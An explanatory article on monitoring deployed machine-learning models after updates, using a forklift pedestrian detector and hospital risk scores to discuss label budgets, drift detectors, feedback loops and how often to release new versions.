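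Checking for bio-creep is much simpler. Once a year, the maker can run the original detector, the best earlier one and the current one on the same new pictures, with enough people in each important group to detect a drop in performance. It can also run the current detector on the old test set to see how much less reliable that set has become. If the detector scores 98.6% on the old pictures and 97.9% on new ones from the same conditions, the old set overstates its performance by 0.7 percentage points.

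## Can monitoring catch a bad update in time?

Some bad versions will pass every test before release, so a manufacturer that updates its model often has to catch them in use. This is hard because a person detector that misses someone reports an empty aisle, just as it would if the aisle were empty.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose an update doubles the miss rate from 2% to 4%, so one forklift misses 20 people a day instead of ten. To check the detector, the maker pays someone to watch randomly chosen stretches of video and label five encounters a day. If the maker accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the doubling, it needs about

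[1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

labels, where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ is the new one. This comes to about 390 labels, which take 78 days to collect. By then the maker will have installed two newer versions. If it tests after a month instead, its 150 labels will reveal the doubling only about 40% of the time.

Adding trucks brings the alarm sooner but doesn't reduce the number of people the detector misses before it. Twenty trucks, each producing five labels a day, would reach 390 labels in about four days, but the detector would miss 200 extra people a day in that time. Whatever the fleet size, it misses about 780 extra people before the alarm because the maker labels only 1% of encounters. Labelling 10% would reduce that number to about 78.

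A bigger failure shows up sooner. If the miss rate jumped to 10%, about 40 labels would be enough, which one truck could collect in eight days. But a failure that affects only a small group can stay hidden for years. If one person in 250 is kneeling and the new version misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises only to about 2.4%. The same test would then need about 8,000 labels, which would take the truck more than four years to collect. The maker would do better to test for this failure directly by driving the truck past a kneeling dummy every week.

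Hospitals have the same shortage of correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan. It adds that clinicians often check average performance by hand and only sporadically, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

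Software can label data with less human effort. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with a model's predictions, but it warns that such labels contain errors. If an automatic labeller on the forklift wrongly recorded a miss in 2% of encounters, an unchanged detector's miss rate would appear to double.

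### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Input-shift detectors compare incoming data with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ, so they need no labels. One that compared the colours in the forklift's pictures would probably flag the grey jackets on the first day. But it couldn't catch a bad update in an unchanged warehouse, because the update wouldn't change the pictures.

*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. For example, fresh paint on a warehouse floor would change every camera image, but the people in those images would still be visible.

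Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If the maker runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. The usual correction splits the 5% among the tests, as an error budget does, but then the inputs have to change more to trigger an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common detectors over simulated 30-day periods and found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive.

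Other detectors track a model's errors, so they need labels, and they can still perform badly. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several on artificial data streams, after trying to adjust each one to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. Two had no setting that achieved this. Of the others, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes on one kind of stream, and Page–Hinkley missed all of them. The detectors that could be adjusted also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would have prompted needless retraining. The paper's own monitor made none of these mistakes, but the test covered only a few simple streams with ten runs each.

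According to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), the model that produces the errors has an important and often overlooked effect on how well a drift detector works. This is another reason to recheck the monitors after each update.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some tools estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 97%, about 30 of them should be wrong. But retraining can change how well confidence matches accuracy, so the estimate may fail after an update, just when the maker needs it. For a pedestrian detector, the estimate also leaves out people the detector misses, because it gives no confidence score for a person it never reported.

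Another approach estimates a model's performance from its surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies it to the object detector of a self-parking car. A Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities, links light, fog, rain and speed to the detector's safety. While the car drives, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate could prompt the car to slow down as fog thickens. It is less useful after an update, because a retrained detector may perform better or worse in fog than the version on which engineers based the probabilities.

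### Estimating performance by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn. Engineers are meant to update these estimates with field data, for example from a detector running in shadow mode. If the vehicle estimates an 80% chance that it is in fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

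The method was tested on a detector trained on photographs taken from cars. The table shows how well the detector found people in the labelled test pictures.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

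The failure in fog is not visible in the overall rate. Only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, but if those cases were independent, they are enough to show that the detector finds fewer than half of people in those conditions. Herd and colleagues weighted each situation by how often it occurred and got the same overall rate of 65%, with about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple average. An engineer could use these results to restrict the vehicle in fog or to collect more data there.

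CUBICS is much weaker at catching a bad update, because it assumes that the failure rate in each situation stays fixed and weights old and new observations equally. A long good record can therefore hide a sudden decline, as it did with the taxiing aircraft's safeguard. The forklift's maker should start a new count for each version, though the estimates for rare situations will be very uncertain at first. The maker would also need stricter alarm thresholds, because it would be testing many situations at once.

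### A second sensor and near misses

Comparing the camera's detector with the forklift's laser scanner is probably the fastest way to monitor it, because the comparison uses every encounter. Suppose the scanner registers 90% of the people the detector misses. The two would then disagree on an average of nine people a day before the bad update and 18 a day after it. If the maker sets the alarm at 15 disagreements in a day, it has a 79% chance of catching the increase on the first day and a 4% chance of a false alarm on a normal day.

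In practice, some disagreements would involve objects rather than people. If the scanner also stops the truck for 100 pallets and posts a day that the detector correctly ignores, the maker has to find nine extra disagreements among more than 100, which takes about nine days. A reviewer could remove most of the irrelevant ones by checking the pictures. Comparing the sensors would still not reveal people whom both missed, such as someone kneeling below the scanner's beam.

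Near misses are rarer but closer to the harm the maker wants to prevent. If one missed detection in 100 leads to a near miss, each truck has one near miss every ten days. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 90 days with one truck or four and a half days with twenty. Near misses can also reveal faults outside the detector, such as worn brakes. But staff who stop trusting the trucks may keep farther away, so the near-miss count can stay low while the detector gets worse.

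### Tests that run continuously

A maker who wants to check every day can use a sequential test, which adds up the evidence as it arrives and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The detection delay depends heavily on the size of the change. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves an upper limit on the delay for one such test. If the change is present from the start, the limit grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change in the monitored quantity, so the limit is about four times as long for a change half as large.

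The limit also grows with the length of the quiet period before the change. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), the new detector took 2.2 to 3.8 more rounds on artificial data each time that period became 2.7 times as long. At that rate, a quiet period 100 times as long would add 10 to 18 rounds. This matters less for a bad update than for a gradual change in the warehouse, because the maker knows when it installed the update and can start a new test that day.

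Restarting matters even more for tests that use a running average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors a model's average error since the test began. If the forklift's miss rate was 2% for 90 days and then 4% for ten, the average over all 100 days would be only 2.2%.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

All of these monitors depend on records that reflect how well the model works. Those records can become misleading when people act on the model's predictions. Suppose the forklift's maker trains a second model on records of near misses to predict which aisles are dangerous. Aisle 4 has ten near misses a month and aisle 5 has three. The model flags aisle 4, so the trucks slow down there, and its near misses fall to one a month. The new records are accurate, but they no longer reflect how dangerous aisle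 4 is when trucks drive at normal speed. When the maker retrains the model on them, the model ranks aisle 5 as more dangerous, and the trucks speed up again in aisle 4.

This problem affects the pedestrian detector less, because a picture contains the same people whether or not the truck stops. But the detector still affects which pictures the truck collects, because a truck that stops for the people it detects will record many pictures of them and only a few of the people it drives past.

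In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect with intensive care records. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict which patients would die. In the next period, they changed the outcome for some patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if doctors had acted on the warning and saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

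In the mildest case, only 5% of the correct warnings saved a patient. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining, so false alarms per 1,000 surviving patients would rise from 560 to 730. The retrained model had learned from patients who looked very ill but survived, which made it worse at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would die. Performance roughly stabilised after one or two retrainings.

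Successful warnings may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be "low risk", to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them as safe. If a tenth of all patients died, these added deaths would about equal the lives saved in the mildest case.

The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), used 130,000 admissions to two health systems and found that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. It found no updating method that worked in every case. In the earlier version, Vaid and colleagues found that neither recording which patients' predictions doctors had acted on nor removing those patients from the data fully restored the lost specificity.

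One model can also contaminate the data for another. When a model that predicted kidney injury prevented 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training records, a new model for predicting death lost about 8% of its specificity. A maker that looked only for feedback from its own model would miss the cause.

### When success looks like failure

Feedback can distort monitoring results even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, and a model raises an alarm for 80 of them. Doctors then prevent 40 of those deteriorations. The records show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%.

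Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it actually was, even though the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital might respond by retraining or abandoning a model that works well.

Their correction adds the prevented cases back. In the example above,

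sensitivity = 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%,

where 20 is the number of patients who deteriorated without an alarm and 40 is the estimated number of prevented cases. The difficulty is estimating the 40. This requires a reliable measure of how much the treatment helps, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether such an estimate has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

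Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays high. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, those patients' deaths will make its predictions look correct.

A more direct remedy is to withhold the model's predictions from a random group and use that group for testing and retraining. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this is generally worthwhile when conditions drift and people act on the predictions. The maker has to choose the group deliberately, because patients who happened to go untreated may differ from the rest. But Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a tool may put patients at risk once it has become part of normal care. The forklift's maker could not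 reasonably switch off pedestrian detection in randomly chosen aisles, though it could withhold the aisle warnings if the trucks drove slowly everywhere during the test.

### A national risk score in Scotland

The best-documented real case is SPARRA, a score that predicts whether a person will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

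The researchers recognised that if version 3 gave high scores to people with a certain condition, and doctors then kept those people out of hospital, version 4 might learn that the condition was harmless. It would then give such people lower scores, and they could lose the care that had protected them. The researchers couldn't measure this effect because they had no recent records from Scotland without the score in use. They proposed giving doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which reduced accuracy slightly but avoided the underestimate.

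Version 4 looked better in tests. When each version picked out the 50,000 people it ranked as most at risk, version 4's group included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die. Some of that advantage could come from the same feedback, since any admissions that doctors prevented because of version 3 would count as false alarms for version 3.

SPARRA shows that the problem can arise in a real system, but not how much harm it does. A limited search up to December 2026 found no measured case of a deployed model getting worse because it was retrained on outcomes it had changed. Hospital data can still illustrate the mechanism. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) found that low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of severe bleeding, predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance at a London hospital. The paper attributes this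 to effective treatment but does not test that explanation.

### How fast can updates come?

The table shows when the forklift's maker would be likely to discover different failures.

| Failure | What could reveal it | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses many more people of every kind. | Disagreements with the scanner | Usually before, within days |
| The miss rate doubles and there is no second sensor. | Random labels | Usually before an injury, but after about 780 extra misses |
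| The detector misses everyone who kneels. | Regular tests with a kneeling dummy | Before, if the maker thought to test for it |
| The detector and the scanner miss the same people. | A near miss or an accident | Possibly after |
| The detector misses someone under a raised load. | The accident | After |
| Retraining makes a dangerous aisle look safe. | A period when trucks drive slowly everywhere | Possibly after, because ordinary records look normal |

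The second row depends on the earlier assumption that one miss in 10,000 causes an injury. At that rate, 780 extra misses would cause an extra injury about 8% of the time. If one miss in 100 caused an injury instead, the maker should expect about eight extra injuries before the alarm.

A reasonable rule is that the maker shouldn't replace a version until it has enough evidence to detect the smallest unacceptable drop in performance. Otherwise it could install a series of bad versions without detecting any of them. If that drop is a doubling of the miss rate and the maker labels randomly chosen cases, it needs 13 labels a day for monthly releases, 56 for weekly ones and 390 for nightly ones. Twenty trucks can pool their labels only if they run the same version.

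Waiting too long is also unsafe, because the warehouse keeps changing. In the earlier example of a slowly changing warehouse with a six-week assessment, the maker had to release a new version at least every seven weeks to stay within its requirement. Five labels a day would not give it enough evidence in time, so it would need at least eight a day or a faster monitor such as the scanner.

More frequent updates may bring little benefit. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared update schedules over six years of emergency department data, using a score of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A model that was never updated averaged 0.875, compared with 0.893 for retraining every six months and 0.892 for retraining every three months. In a test of SPARRA's design, Liley and colleagues found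 that a model trained on data up to May 2014 performed about as well in 2017 as in 2015. Warehouses may change faster than hospitals, but a maker should measure the benefit of a faster schedule before accepting less time to check each version.
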